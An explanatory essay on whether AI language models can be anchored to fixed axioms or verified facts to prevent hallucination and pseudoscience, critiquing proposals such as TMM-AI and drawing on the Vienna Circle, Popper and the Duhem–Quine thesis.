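# Can an AI system be anchored to a fixed layer of axioms or verified facts so that it does not fabricate or produce pseudoscience?

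## What a truth layer is and what it would have to do

A truth layer is a fixed set of axioms, rules or facts that an AI system's outputs must agree with, or follow from, before the system releases them. The idea attracts interest today mostly because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write fluently on almost any subject but sometimes write things that are false. The layer could be a proof checker, a rule book or a database of vetted facts. How much it can achieve depends on what it contains and how ordinary English sentences are compared with it.

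### Why fluent text can be false

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, developers run it over a huge body of text and adjust it until it predicts each token well from the tokens before it. Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?*, describe the goal as estimating how likely a whole text is, one token at a time:

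p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N−1)

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of its first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Nothing in this calculation compares a sentence with the world. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text also has no labels for true and false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to imitate. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only predict a likely-looking date. Learning theorists have worked out how many errors of this sort to expect. When researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, who worked on the OpenAI study, it confidently gave three different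 titles, all wrong. Later stages of training remove some of these errors but not all of them.

Falsehoods also come from outside the model. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with search results, found a real web page with an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers and cited it as fact.

### Hallucination, fabrication and pseudoscience

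Researchers call such outputs hallucinations but define the term differently. OpenAI defines them as "plausible but false statements". Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also include text that no external evidence supports. In one of their examples, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be correct, but it isn't in the reference text, so under the wider definition it is a hallucination. The wider definition suits a truth layer better, because a layer can compare an output only with its own contents. Hallucination here therefore means a plausible, confident output that is false or unsupported.

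Fabrication is narrower than hallucination and means inventing facts, sources or results. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists it as one form of hallucination, alongside factual error and logical contradiction. Faithfulness is a separate property. An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, as the sentence about the bees did, whether or not the source is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, revised July 2025) defines a statement as pseudoscientific if it meets two conditions. It must conflict with the most reliable knowledge currently available on its subject, and it must belong to a doctrine that its major proponents try to present as the most reliable knowledge on that subject. Under this definition, an otherwise good chemistry book that gets the structure of DNA wrong contains an error but no pseudoscience.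 A creationist book is pseudoscientific where it denies that humans share ancestors with other primates, but not where it describes DNA correctly. Philosophers still argue over the general criterion, although they agree on most particular cases, including astrology and homeopathy.

Preventing fabrication does not necessarily prevent pseudoscience. An otherwise sensible answer can contain a made-up citation without promoting pseudoscience. A model can also describe homeopathy exactly as homeopathic textbooks do, inventing nothing, and still produce pseudoscience if it presents homeopathy as sound medicine.

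The words "currently available" imply a standard that changes over time, which is a problem for any fixed layer. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but according to the same encyclopedia entry, asserting it today as more than a very useful approximation would be pseudoscientific. Pseudoscience also often presents science as "a closed and finished doctrine", according to the entry, and a truth layer that nobody could revise would come close to doing the same.

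### Axioms, derivations and the rings of Mars

The strictest kind of truth layer uses formal logic. A formal system starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules of inference, which allow one statement to be derived from others. A derivation is a finite list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that it is always possible to decide whether a given list is a derivation in the system. A machine can do this check without any knowledge of the subject, which is much of the appeal.

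Suppose a layer has two axioms: all planets have rings, and Mars is a planet.

1. For every x, if x is a planet, then x has rings. (axiom)
2. Mars is a planet. (axiom)
3. If Mars is a planet, then Mars has rings. (from line 1, putting Mars for x)
4. Mars has rings. (from lines 2 and 3)

Every step is correct, but the conclusion is false because Mars has no rings, according to NASA's *Mars Facts*. Logicians call such an argument valid, which means that if its premises are true, its form guarantees that its conclusion is true. Validity does not require the statements themselves to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates this with a valid argument that all toasters are time-travel devices.

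A checker is sound if it accepts only what follows from the stated axioms. A sound checker would correctly accept the four lines above. Logicians also call an argument sound when it is valid and all its premises are true, and in that sense the Mars argument is unsound. So a sound checker ensures that the proofs it accepts follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true.

A system is consistent if it never derives both a statement and its negation. The two Mars axioms are consistent because one can describe without contradiction a solar system in which every planet has rings, even though ours is not like that. Now suppose an editor adds a third axiom, that Mars has no rings. The layer then yields both "Mars has rings" and "Mars has no rings", and any statement can be derived from that contradiction. For example, if Mars has rings, then it is also true that either Mars has rings or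 the Moon is made of cheese. Since Mars has no rings, the Moon must be made of cheese. An inconsistent layer would therefore pass every claim checked against it. A program may well find the contradiction, but deciding which of the three axioms to remove requires observing Mars, because logic alone does not settle it.

All of this applies to formulas, but people ask questions in English. Their questions must first be formalized, which means translated into formal statements that a machine can check. English sentences can be ambiguous. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may describe what the royal couple are doing or who they are, and different conclusions follow. A textbook sentence such as "planets have rings" is also ambiguous. The derivation works if the translator reads it as "all planets", but fails at line 3 if the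 translator reads it as "some planets". The checker only checks the formula it receives, so after a bad translation it can return a valid proof that doesn't answer the user's question.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but is not checked as part of that guarantee. Here it includes the checking program, the computer that runs it, the translation from English and both axioms. The falsehood about Mars came from an axiom, and the rest of the trusted base worked.

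### Claims that a proof can settle and claims that it cannot

Some claims can be settled with only definitions and proof. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that answers 50 when asked for 5 + 5 × 5. The rules of arithmetic give 30, and no observation could change that. For claims of this type, a layer of axioms with a sound checker can come close to preventing fabrication, as long as the formula matches what the user meant.

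"Mars has no rings" is an empirical claim. Its truth depends on the world, so settling it takes observation, and it may not stay true. NASA expects the moon Phobos to crash into Mars or break apart in about 50 million years, which could leave a dusty ring around the planet. If a ring forms, an axiom stating that Mars has none would become false without a mistake in any derivation. Few changes can be predicted that far ahead. A country's prime minister, for example, can change overnight.

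A proof can still show that a conclusion is true if its premises are, but the premises have to come from observation, records or testimony. Most pseudoscience consists of empirical claims. Homeopathic doctrine can be free of contradiction, so the axioms of logic alone will not exclude it. The first condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of pseudoscience concerns the best available knowledge of a subject, which, according to the entry, leaves the practical decision to specialists in that subject.

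### Three kinds of layer

Proposals for a truth layer differ in what they hold fixed. One kind fixes a set of axioms and uses a checker to release a statement only if it follows from them or, in looser versions, does not contradict them. With the two Mars axioms, either version would release the false statement "Mars has rings" and block the true statement "Mars has no rings", which is worse than having no layer.

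Another kind is a curated store of facts, such as a set of documents or a knowledge graph, which is a database of triples like (Phobos, orbits, Mars) that each link two things by a relation. The system looks claims up instead of deriving them, and it can guarantee only that its output is faithful to the store. Alansari and Luqman warn that methods for detecting hallucination by looking claims up are extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside knowledge.

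A combined layer stores facts and uses rules to draw conclusions from them. If it stores the facts that Phobos orbits Mars and that Mars is a planet, the rule "whatever orbits a planet is a moon" leads to the correct conclusion that Phobos is a moon. But the same rule also classifies every spacecraft orbiting Mars as a moon, so rules need as much curation as facts. One working example is FOLK, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as a method for checking online claims with predicates of first-order logic, the formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not". FOLK also writes explanations for human fact-checkers.

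### Three places where a layer can act

Any of these layers can act on the training data, during generation, or as a filter on finished answers, and where it acts determines what anyone can guarantee about a particular answer. Agrawal and colleagues classify uses of knowledge graphs in much the same way.

Developers can convert a store's contents into text and train the model on it. One method, SKILL, used sentences generated from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. A checker can also supply rewards during training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifiable reward as one that comes from a simple deterministic function rather than another large model. This reward is usually a yes or no on the final result. Training of this kind changes what the model tends to write, but it does not check the model's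 answers against the layer once training ends.

The evidence on whether such training makes models more truthful in general is mixed. A survey by Wang and colleagues, which stops at June 2025, reports several studies in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, hallucinated more than ordinary models. It also warns that the structured text makes the errors more persuasive. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 has significantly fewer hallucinations, especially when it reasons, but that they still occur. Whether or not reasoning reduces hallucinations, the written steps are still predicted text, and they become a derivation only if something checks them.

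The usual method during generation is retrieval. KAPING, for example, identifies the things a question mentions, finds triples about them in a knowledge graph, and gives these to the model along with the question. If asked about the rings of Mars, the model would receive entries on Mars. It would still write its answer by predicting tokens, and nothing in plain retrieval forces it to follow the entries. Stricter designs confine the model's reasoning to paths that exist in the graph. Shao finds that retrieval can improve accuracy but that hallucinations persist.

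A filter works on a finished draft. It splits the draft into claims, compares each with the layer, and then releases, corrects or withholds the answer. Because it can stop an answer that fails, a filter is the natural place to guarantee that every released claim agrees with the layer. But the guarantee depends on whatever does the splitting and comparing. In knowledge-graph-based retrofitting, a language model extracts the factual statements from the draft and validates them, so that model becomes part of the trusted base. Alansari and Luqman conclude from their review that no single approach completely removes hallucination, and they favour combining approaches.

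### Four questions for every case

Systems that go by very different names become comparable once one asks the same four things about each.

- What is in the layer? Axioms of arithmetic, clauses of a company policy and entries about planets support quite different promises. It matters above all whether the contents are claims that proof can settle or empirical ones.

- Who put it there? Somebody wrote "all planets have rings". A layer takes over the knowledge and the mistakes of its authors, and since empirical claims change, it also matters who may correct an entry and how quickly they do it.

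- How does the system match an ordinary sentence to the layer? The match may be the work of a logician, a search engine or another language model. An error at this point leaves the layer intact and the answer wrong.

- What happens to a claim that the layer does not cover? Imagine a store that lists the rings of Saturn and has no entry on rings for Mars. The system could let "Mars has rings" through unchecked, or treat the missing entry as proof that there are none, which happens to be right for Mars and would be wrong for any ringed planet that the editors had overlooked. Or it could abstain, which means refusing to answer when it cannot support an answer. OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions, give an idea of the price. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong.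 Their shares of right answers were nearly the same, 22% and 24%. Abstention had replaced a great many errors, and it left more than half of the questions without an answer.

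## TMM-AI: an axiom filter said to end hallucination

TMM-AI is a design for a filter that checks a language model's answers against a short list of axioms and discards any answer that breaks one. Jia Longdong, who writes in English as Kucius Teng, published it in 2026 on a Chinese site for software developers. It is about as simple as a truth layer can be, and Teng claims it stops hallucination at the source.

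### Truth above model above method

TMM stands for truth, model and method, the three levels of a theory of science in Teng's *贾子科学定理(Kucius Science Theorem)* (2026). The theory ranks truth above model and model above method. Truths hold without exception within stated boundaries, and Teng's standard example is 1 + 1 = 2. Models, such as those used to forecast the weather, explain and predict. Methods are tools such as experiments and statistics, which may be used to test a model but never to overrule a truth.

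In *TMM-AI公理驱动零幻觉架构* ("TMM-AI Axiom-Driven Zero-Hallucination Architecture"), Teng applies this ranking to language models. The axioms make up the "Truth Layer", and hallucination becomes "illegal generation unconstrained by the Truth Layer". Teng adds that an error is not the same thing as a hallucination. The sample axioms are logical consistency, physical feasibility, medical contraindications (reasons why a patient must not receive a treatment) and non-negativity. The model has to produce structured records or logical formulas instead of free text, and the system then works in four steps:

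1. The model generates several candidate answers.
2. A constraint engine checks each candidate against every axiom and discards any that violates one.
3. The system scores and ranks the remaining candidates.
4. It outputs the best one.

If no candidate survives, the system tries again or refuses to answer.

### A theorem that is true by definition

Teng also offers a "core engineering theorem". Let T be the set of axioms, and let t(o) = True mean that output o satisfies axiom t. The theorem then runs:

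If t(o) = True for every output o and every axiom t in T, the system has zero hallucination.

This is true only because of how Teng defines hallucination. Replacing the word with its definition turns the theorem into "if every output satisfies the axioms, no output escapes them". That holds for any list of axioms, including false ones. It holds even for an empty list, because an output cannot break an axiom that does not exist, so a chatbot with no filter would meet the theorem's condition.

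To prove that the filter stops hallucinations in the usual sense, Teng would have to show that every false or unsupported output violates at least one axiom, which the theorem does not address.

### An invented cure rate

Suppose a user asks how well metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, works. One of the model's candidates is that metformin cures 64% of patients. The number is fictional, and metformin lowers blood sugar without curing the disease. The filter applies its four sample axioms:

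- Logical consistency: the claim contains no contradiction.
- Physical feasibility: no law of physics prevents a drug from curing 64% of patients.
- Medical contraindications: the claim does not recommend metformin to anyone who must not take it.
- Non-negativity: 64 is greater than zero.

The claim passes the filter. A candidate with a cure rate of 46% and the true statement that metformin lowers blood sugar would also pass. The scoring step would have to pick out the true statement, but Teng does not explain how. The filter would stop a cure rate of −10%, but a model trained to write plausible text is unlikely to produce one.

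To catch the false figure, the layer would need the results of metformin trials. It would then be a store of facts, which would need entries for every drug and someone to update them. Teng's theory makes this difficult because it classes papers and experiments as "truth candidates", not as science. Applied strictly, this rule would keep trial results out of the truth layer. It would also exclude the contraindications that Teng lists as an axiom, since doctors learned those by observing patients.

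### What the published code does

Some critics doubted that any code for the system existed. A longer paper on the theory, *贾子理论(Kucius Theory)体系架构、学术权力重构与 AI 工程化落地研究*, responds with a short program that does not call a language model. The program makes three "candidates" by putting a label in front of the user's own text. It keeps a candidate only if the text contains the exact wording of every axiom, then returns the first one kept, without any scoring, or the word "REJECTED" if none pass.

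If the only axiom is "Mars has no rings", the program rejects the question "How many rings does Mars have?" because it does not contain that sentence. The program accepts "It is a lie that Mars has no rings", which contains the axiom word for word but denies it. The paper presents the program as a sample and refers readers to a public repository for the complete code, which may do better, but matching words cannot establish whether a claim is physically feasible.

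Another program, in *贾子 TMM元规则* ("Kucius TMM Meta-Rule"), scores whole models instead of single answers. Its example has one axiom, that outputs must not be negative, and a toy model that doubles the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The program uses no test data and simply sets accuracy to 0.9. It gives half the weight to the axioms, 0.3 to the model's structure and 0.2 to accuracy:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.905

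The sample output nevertheless lists a final score of 0.81. The accompanying text describes the axiom check as a veto, but the code averages the results and passes any model that averages above 0.8. A model that broke one axiom in ten would score 0.9 and pass.

### The reported results

Teng reports that TMM-AI reduced hallucination from 40–60% to 0–5%. The longer paper gives a more specific result, a fall from about 40% to 3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and claims that the system works with 18 models. Neither document describes the questions or the people who judged the answers, gives the number of answers, or provides a dataset. No independent replication appears to have been published.

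The figures also fit poorly with the theorem. If hallucination means breaking an axiom, and the filter discards every answer that breaks one, the rate should be zero. A rate of up to 5% suggests that the filter sometimes fails or that the testers used a different definition. If they counted any false statement as a hallucination, the theorem does not explain their result. They would also have to report how often the system refused to answer, because a filter can reduce errors by refusing more questions.

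Readers can dispute the test design in HKU Business School's *AI大語言模型幻覺控制能力深度評測報告* (2025), a report on how well language models control hallucination, but they can't do the same for TMM-AI's figures. The HKU researchers tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. They distinguished statements that conflict with the real world from those that depart from the context the model was given. To find factual errors, they used information-retrieval questions, questions containing false facts and questions with contradictory premises.

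### Why the idea appeals, and the case against falsifiability

Anyone can read a rule such as non-negativity, and it gives the same result every time, however persuasive the answer is. TMM-AI also refuses to answer rather than break a rule. These are advantages for narrow tasks. For example, a hospital program that checks prescriptions against a list of contraindications can block a dangerous one if the list is right and the program has the patient's details.

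Teng wants certainty of this kind for science as a whole, and mainly criticizes falsifiability, the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that observation be able to refute scientific claims. Teng objects that no observation could refute 1 + 1 = 2, so the requirement excludes some of the most certain knowledge people have. Observation cannot refute the requirement either, so in Teng's view it fails its own test. Teng accepts attempts at refutation as a useful tool, but argues that a tool should not define science. Teng also argues that Einstein extended physics to high speeds rather than overthrowing Newton's mechanics, and that Newton's theory remains correct for large, slow objects.

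Mathematicians reach certainty through proof, and engineers still use Newton's mechanics. But no one could have worked out from arithmetic how fast an object must move before Newton's equations become noticeably wrong. The theory's documents also classify relativity inconsistently. The *Kucius Science Theorem* lists it as a model, while the longer paper treats relativity's core conclusions as truths that Newtonian mechanics may not contradict.

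The ranking also makes mistakes hard to correct. According to the longer paper, when an experiment conflicts with a truth, the fault must lie with the method or the limits of the model. An axiom that was wrong from the start could therefore survive any amount of contrary evidence. *TMM-AutoAudit v1.0*, a related proposal to replace peer review, has five hard-coded axioms that nobody can change, and it claims to be valid because it meets its own standard. That shows at most that the system is consistent, and a consistent axiom, such as "all planets have rings", can still be false.

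The theory also would not necessarily keep out pseudoscience. The longer paper predicts that the meridian theory of traditional Chinese medicine, which describes channels that carry vital energy through the body, will count as science if it meets the requirement for a clear structure. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would also require comparing meridian theory with the best available knowledge of the body.

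### Facts with revisable scores

Another proposal, the "ratchet", would let the contents of the layer change. Each fact has a credibility score from −100 to +100, and the type of evidence behind it limits the score. A fact supported only by case reports can score at most +20. The limit is +65 for a single randomised trial and +85 for several consistent trials or a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Weaker evidence can add no more than about 15 points to the score from the strongest evidence, so many anecdotes cannot outweigh a good trial. Bedrock facts, such as the basic laws of physics, are very resistant to change.

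When new evidence conflicts with a fact, the system can narrow the fact or lower its score. In the proposal's example, the claim that a drug extends the lives of people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, has a score of +78 based on data from adults. New data then show no benefit in children. The system keeps the +78 for adults and adds a claim, with a score of +60, that the drug does not work in children. If the original score had been +30, the system would instead reduce it to +20.

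The ratchet would handle the metformin claim better than TMM-AI because an invented cure rate has no evidence behind it. But a person or program still has to find the studies, grade them and decide which claims they affect. If that person or program mistook a fabricated study for a real randomised trial, the false claim could score as high as +65. The proposal also has no formula for the drop from +30 to +20 and no test results, and its proposer asks for help making the ratchet computable.

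### A verified theory of everything

Geoffrey Howland's *LLM → Prolog → LLM* (2026) proposes to trace every statement to a source. A language model takes turns with Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. The language model interprets the question and suggests what to write. Prolog checks the suggestion for consistency and traces each fact to an entry in the knowledge base. Howland claims that this eliminates hallucination "by construction", since Prolog rejects any statement without a source. For example, it would reject an invented cure rate unless someone had entered that rate in the knowledge base.

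The paper is part of Cymatic K-Space Mechanics, Howland's purported derivation of all known physics from a two-dimensional hexagonal lattice. In this framework, a particle is a torus, or doughnut shape, with a surface area of exactly 84 bits. Standard physics has no such result. If Howland entered it in the knowledge base and a user asked for the surface area of a particle, the system could answer "84 bits" and cite its source. Every step could be logically correct, so Prolog would not reject the answer. The system would, however, reject the standard description of a particle if it contradicted Howland's entries.

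Howland, unlike Teng, welcomes falsification and proposes a test with data from LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves. But that test is separate from the filter, because Prolog applies the axioms without checking them against LIGO's data. The same software would enforce a standard physics textbook just as strictly. A statement that passes the filter agrees with the knowledge base, but the user still has to decide whether to trust the person who wrote that knowledge base.

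### How models respond to plausible pseudo-facts

Filters for ordinary text often use a language model to work out what a sentence claims. TMM-AutoAudit, for example, combines a language model with symbolic reasoning. If false but plausible material can mislead that model, the filter may fail even when its axioms are right. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called LoFa, short for "logical fallacy", to test how well models resist such material.

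LoFa has 1,952 questions with answers that can be checked against Wikipedia. For each question, a program collected true facts from Wikipedia, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 played a "pseudoscientist" and forged plausible facts to support a wrong answer. Ten AI writers, each using a different logical fallacy, then turned this mixture into 19,492 persuasive arguments. An automated checker, which agreed with a panel of five people more than 95% of the time, confirmed that each argument contained the intended fallacy.

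The researchers first asked a model the question and continued only if it answered correctly. They then gave it the false claim alone, for example that silicon is the most abundant element in Earth's crust (it is oxygen), and stopped if the model accepted it. Models that passed both steps faced up to three fallacious arguments, and the researchers repeated the question after each one. They calculated resistance as follows:

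resistance = cases with no wrong answer after three arguments ÷ cases that passed both earlier steps

An expression of uncertainty did not count as a wrong answer.

Average resistance was about 60% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model, 77% for the largest, 84% for GPT-4 and 89% for DeepSeek-V3, which therefore still gave up a correct answer in roughly one case in ten. Resistance also varied widely by type of fallacy. On one set of questions, the largest Llama model resisted 90% of red herrings, which distract from the subject, but only 19% of equivocations, which switch between two meanings of a word. GPT-4 resisted 39% of appeals to authority on the same set. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its score by 7% to 13% for most fallacies but lowered it by about 2% for appeals to authority.

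The scores may not apply to newer models, because the tested models are older than today's leading systems and the researchers tested the closed ones between May and July 2025. The arguments also mixed forged facts with bad logic, and the main experiment did not test the same facts in a well-reasoned argument, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the forged facts alone. However, the writers received the same forged facts for all ten fallacies, so the differences between fallacies probably reflect how each argument used those facts.

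TMM-AI's sample axioms would not have corrected the models that gave in and accepted the claim about silicon. That claim contains no contradiction, breaks no law of physics and involves no negative quantity. To reject it, the layer would need an entry on the composition of Earth's crust, which geologists know from analysing rocks.

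## The Vienna Circle: founding science on logic and observation

The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna from 1924 to 1936 under the philosopher Moritz Schlick. Its members included the logician Rudolf Carnap, the social scientist Otto Neurath and the mathematician Kurt Gödel. They disagreed about many things but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006), they shared a view of what justifies a statement. They held that statements in logic and mathematics, which carry no information about the world, are justified by proof from stated axioms, while statements in the empirical sciences are justified by successful tests against observation. They did not count a statement as knowledge if neither proof nor observation could support it.

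The members of the Vienna Circle tried to work out what it would take to build a truth layer for all of science from logic and observation, and they found many of the problems themselves.

### Carnap's construction of the world

In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World", 1928), Carnap tried to define the concepts of science step by step from one person's experience. He started from elementary experiences, each of which is everything the person experiences at one moment. The only relation he assumed between them was remembered similarity. He had to define even colours from these experiences and this relation.

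A simplified example shows how Carnap's method could derive qualities from resemblances between experiences. Suppose experience 1 resembles experience 2, and 2 resembles 3, but 1 does not resemble 3. The largest groups whose members all resemble each other are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and Carnap's method treats each group as a quality. If experience 1 contained red, 2 contained red and blue, and 3 contained blue, then {1, 2} corresponds to red and {2, 3} to blue, though nobody had to name a colour to form the groups.

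The philosopher Nelson Goodman later showed that the method can fail. Suppose experience 1 contains red and blue, 2 contains blue and green, and 3 contains red and green. Every pair shares a colour, so all three form a single group. The method then produces one quality common to all three, although they have none in common, and misses the three real colours.

Carnap went on from qualities to physical objects, other people's minds and social institutions, but only sketched the later stages. He described each point in space and time with four numbers and assigned qualities to the points so that the resulting world was as simple as experience allowed. New experience could change the assignments. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) praised Carnap as the first empiricist to take serious steps towards such a reduction, but argued that it failed at the step to physical objects. Carnap gave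 rules for deciding when to assert that a quality "is at" a point, but he never defined "is at" in terms of experience and logic. Without that definition, nobody can translate a sentence about a physical object into sentences about experience. For example, nobody could derive "Mars has no rings" from a complete record of what an astronomer saw by definition and logic alone.

Historians dispute whether Carnap wanted a secure foundation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows scholars who think he mainly aimed to show how scientific concepts fit together, and began with personal experience because it made this easier. It also reports evidence that he briefly wanted one around 1930. He later gave up the idea of translating statements about objects into statements about experience.

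### A test of meaning

In December 1929 the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein told two members of the Circle that the sense of a proposition is the method of its verification. The Circle turned this into a test by which a statement that logic alone could not settle had meaning only if some conceivable observation would verify it. The observation did not have to be possible in practice, so "There are mountains on the far side of the Moon" had meaning before any spacecraft could photograph that side.

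The Vienna Circle's target was metaphysics. Carnap's best-known example was Martin Heidegger's sentence "The nothing itself nothings". Carnap argued that Heidegger had used "nothing" as if it named a thing and that no observation could count for or against the sentence. He therefore called it meaningless rather than false.

Both true and false statements can pass this test. "Mars has rings" passes because astronomers can check by looking. Claims that homeopathy cures diseases also pass, because doctors can run trials. Accounts of pseudoscience often include the Circle's test, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pseudoscience points out that the Circle designed it to separate science from metaphysics.

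The test also excluded too much. The law that all copper conducts electricity covers every piece of copper, past, present and future, but scientists can examine only finitely many. They can never verify the law conclusively, so under the strict test it has no meaning. Schlick responded by treating laws as rules for producing statements about single cases, which observers can verify. The mathematician Hans Hahn preferred to keep laws as statements and weaken the test. By 1936 Carnap required only that observation could confirm a statement to some extent.

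Words such as "soluble" caused another problem. One could try to define a soluble object as one that dissolves if someone puts it in water. But in the standard logic of the time an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a stone that never touches water would count as soluble. Carnap proposed a weaker rule:

If x is in water, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves.

The rule no longer misclassifies the dry stone, but it leaves open whether the stone is soluble. Because the rule gives only part of the meaning of "soluble", the word no longer reduces to observations.

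The weakened test no longer excluded metaphysics. Suppose a chemical theory predicts that a strip of paper will turn red. Adding "the Absolute is lazy" to the theory leaves that prediction unchanged, so a red strip appears to confirm the combination, including the claim about the Absolute. By 1950 Carl Hempel, a long-time associate of the Circle, thought it "useless to continue to search" for an adequate test based on deducing observations.

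### Observation reports and the ship at sea

The Circle called basic observation reports "protocol sentences". Carnap at first held that they need no verification, which would have made them the fixed facts of the system. Neurath argued in *Protocol Sentences* (1932) that scientists may have to discard any protocol sentence.

For Neurath, a complete protocol sentence names the observer and records several events. In his example, Otto perceives a table at 3:15, puts this into words in his head at 3:16 and has a written protocol at 3:17. Each stage can go wrong. Otto might hallucinate the table, or he might see a bird and write "table" to amuse himself.

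Neurath also imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that he saw only a table in the room, and with his right that he saw only a bird. Science cannot accept both reports, so scientists must discard at least one of these protocol sentences. Neurath saw no good reason why they should not also discard a protocol sentence that conflicts with a large body of laws and other reports, and he concluded that science has no set of certain reports to start from. Scientists, he wrote, are "like sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea". They can replace parts of the ship, but they can never take it apart in dry dock and rebuild it from the best materials.

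Neurath compared the procedure to a sorting machine whose gears are the accepted laws and facts. Someone throws in a protocol sentence, and if it leads to a contradiction, a bell rings. People must then either replace the sentence or rebuild the machine, and Neurath gave no general rule for choosing between the two. TMM-AI's constraint engine works similarly, except that TMM-AI has no provision for rebuilding the machine.

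Schlick thought this gave up too much. He objected in 1934 that if agreement among statements were all that mattered, a fairy tale without contradictions would be as good as a chemistry textbook. He looked for certainty in momentary observations such as "here now blue", which he thought nobody could get wrong while making them. But once the observer writes the sentence down, it becomes an ordinary report that may be mistaken, so even if Schlick was right, no database could store that certainty.

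Neurath has a partial defence against the fairy tale. His protocol sentences name their observers, so scientists can ask who saw something and whether that person is reliable. Deception is still possible, since a fraud can write protocols too. Carnap moved towards Neurath's view, and by 1934 he accepted that every scientific statement is open to revision.

### Why a failed prediction does not identify the false axiom

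The physicist Pierre Duhem had argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction O from a hypothesis H, a physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, for example about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the reasoning runs:

1. If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O is true.
2. O is false.
3. So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Logic does not settle which assumption is at fault. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. Pigliucci's *The Demarcation Problem* recounts that they kept the theory, which soon led to the discovery of Neptune. The faulty assumption was that they had counted all the planets. Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, and astronomers again looked for an unknown planet. They found none, and Einstein's general theory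 of relativity eventually explained the orbit.

Pigliucci separates two ideas that philosophers often combine as the Duhem–Quine thesis. Duhem's adjustments stay within the theory under test, while Quine's can extend to everything people believe. Quine argued that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". In his view, people can keep any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough other beliefs, and no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic. He noted a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by revising the law of the excluded middle, the rule that a statement is either true or not true.

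Quine also attacked the idea that some statements, called analytic, are true by meaning alone. Such statements would be ideal for a permanent layer. He argued that attempts to explain "analytic" are circular, because they rely on synonymy or definition, which lead back to analyticity. He did not know whether "Everything green is extended" is analytic, and he blamed the word "analytic", since he understood "green" and "extended".

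Suppose an axiom falsely states that all planets have rings. A telescope image of Mars without rings refutes it only if we assume that the telescope would have shown them. An editor who wants to keep the axiom can instead blame the telescope, the weather or the astronomer. By ranking truth above method, Teng decides in advance to protect every axiom in this way.

It doesn't follow that all choices are equally reasonable. Pigliucci, drawing on Quine, points out that anyone who wants to keep astrology would have to reject nearly all of established science, which is far too much to give up.

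### Falsifiability and the search for a criterion

Karl Popper, who discussed the Circle's ideas with its members but never joined, replaced verification with falsifiability, the requirement that some conceivable observation could refute a scientific claim. No number of copper samples can verify that all copper conducts electricity, but one sample that doesn't conduct would refute it. Popper was impressed that Einstein had predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, which astronomers could check during the eclipse of 1919. He was less impressed by the psychologist Alfred Adler. When Popper described a child's case to him that same year, Adler immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

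Duhem's argument also applies to falsifiability, because scientists can rescue a theory from a failed prediction by changing an auxiliary assumption. Falsifiability also lets in doctrines that Popper wanted to exclude. Astrology, for example, is falsifiable, since researchers have tested it thoroughly and refuted it. Popper answered that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept refutation. But then the verdict depends on how people behave over time, which a program cannot discover from a single sentence.

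The philosopher Imre Lakatos raised a more basic difficulty. Falsifiability is a matter of logical form, so a theory can meet the requirement without any evidence in its favour, as the claim "Mars has rings" does.

Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, wanted philosophers to stop looking for such a criterion. Pigliucci reports that Laudan thought an ideal criterion would state conditions that every science meets and nothing else does, but that scientific activities are too varied for this. He also thought critics were seldom right to call doctrines such as creationism untestable in principle. He recommended dropping the word "pseudoscience".

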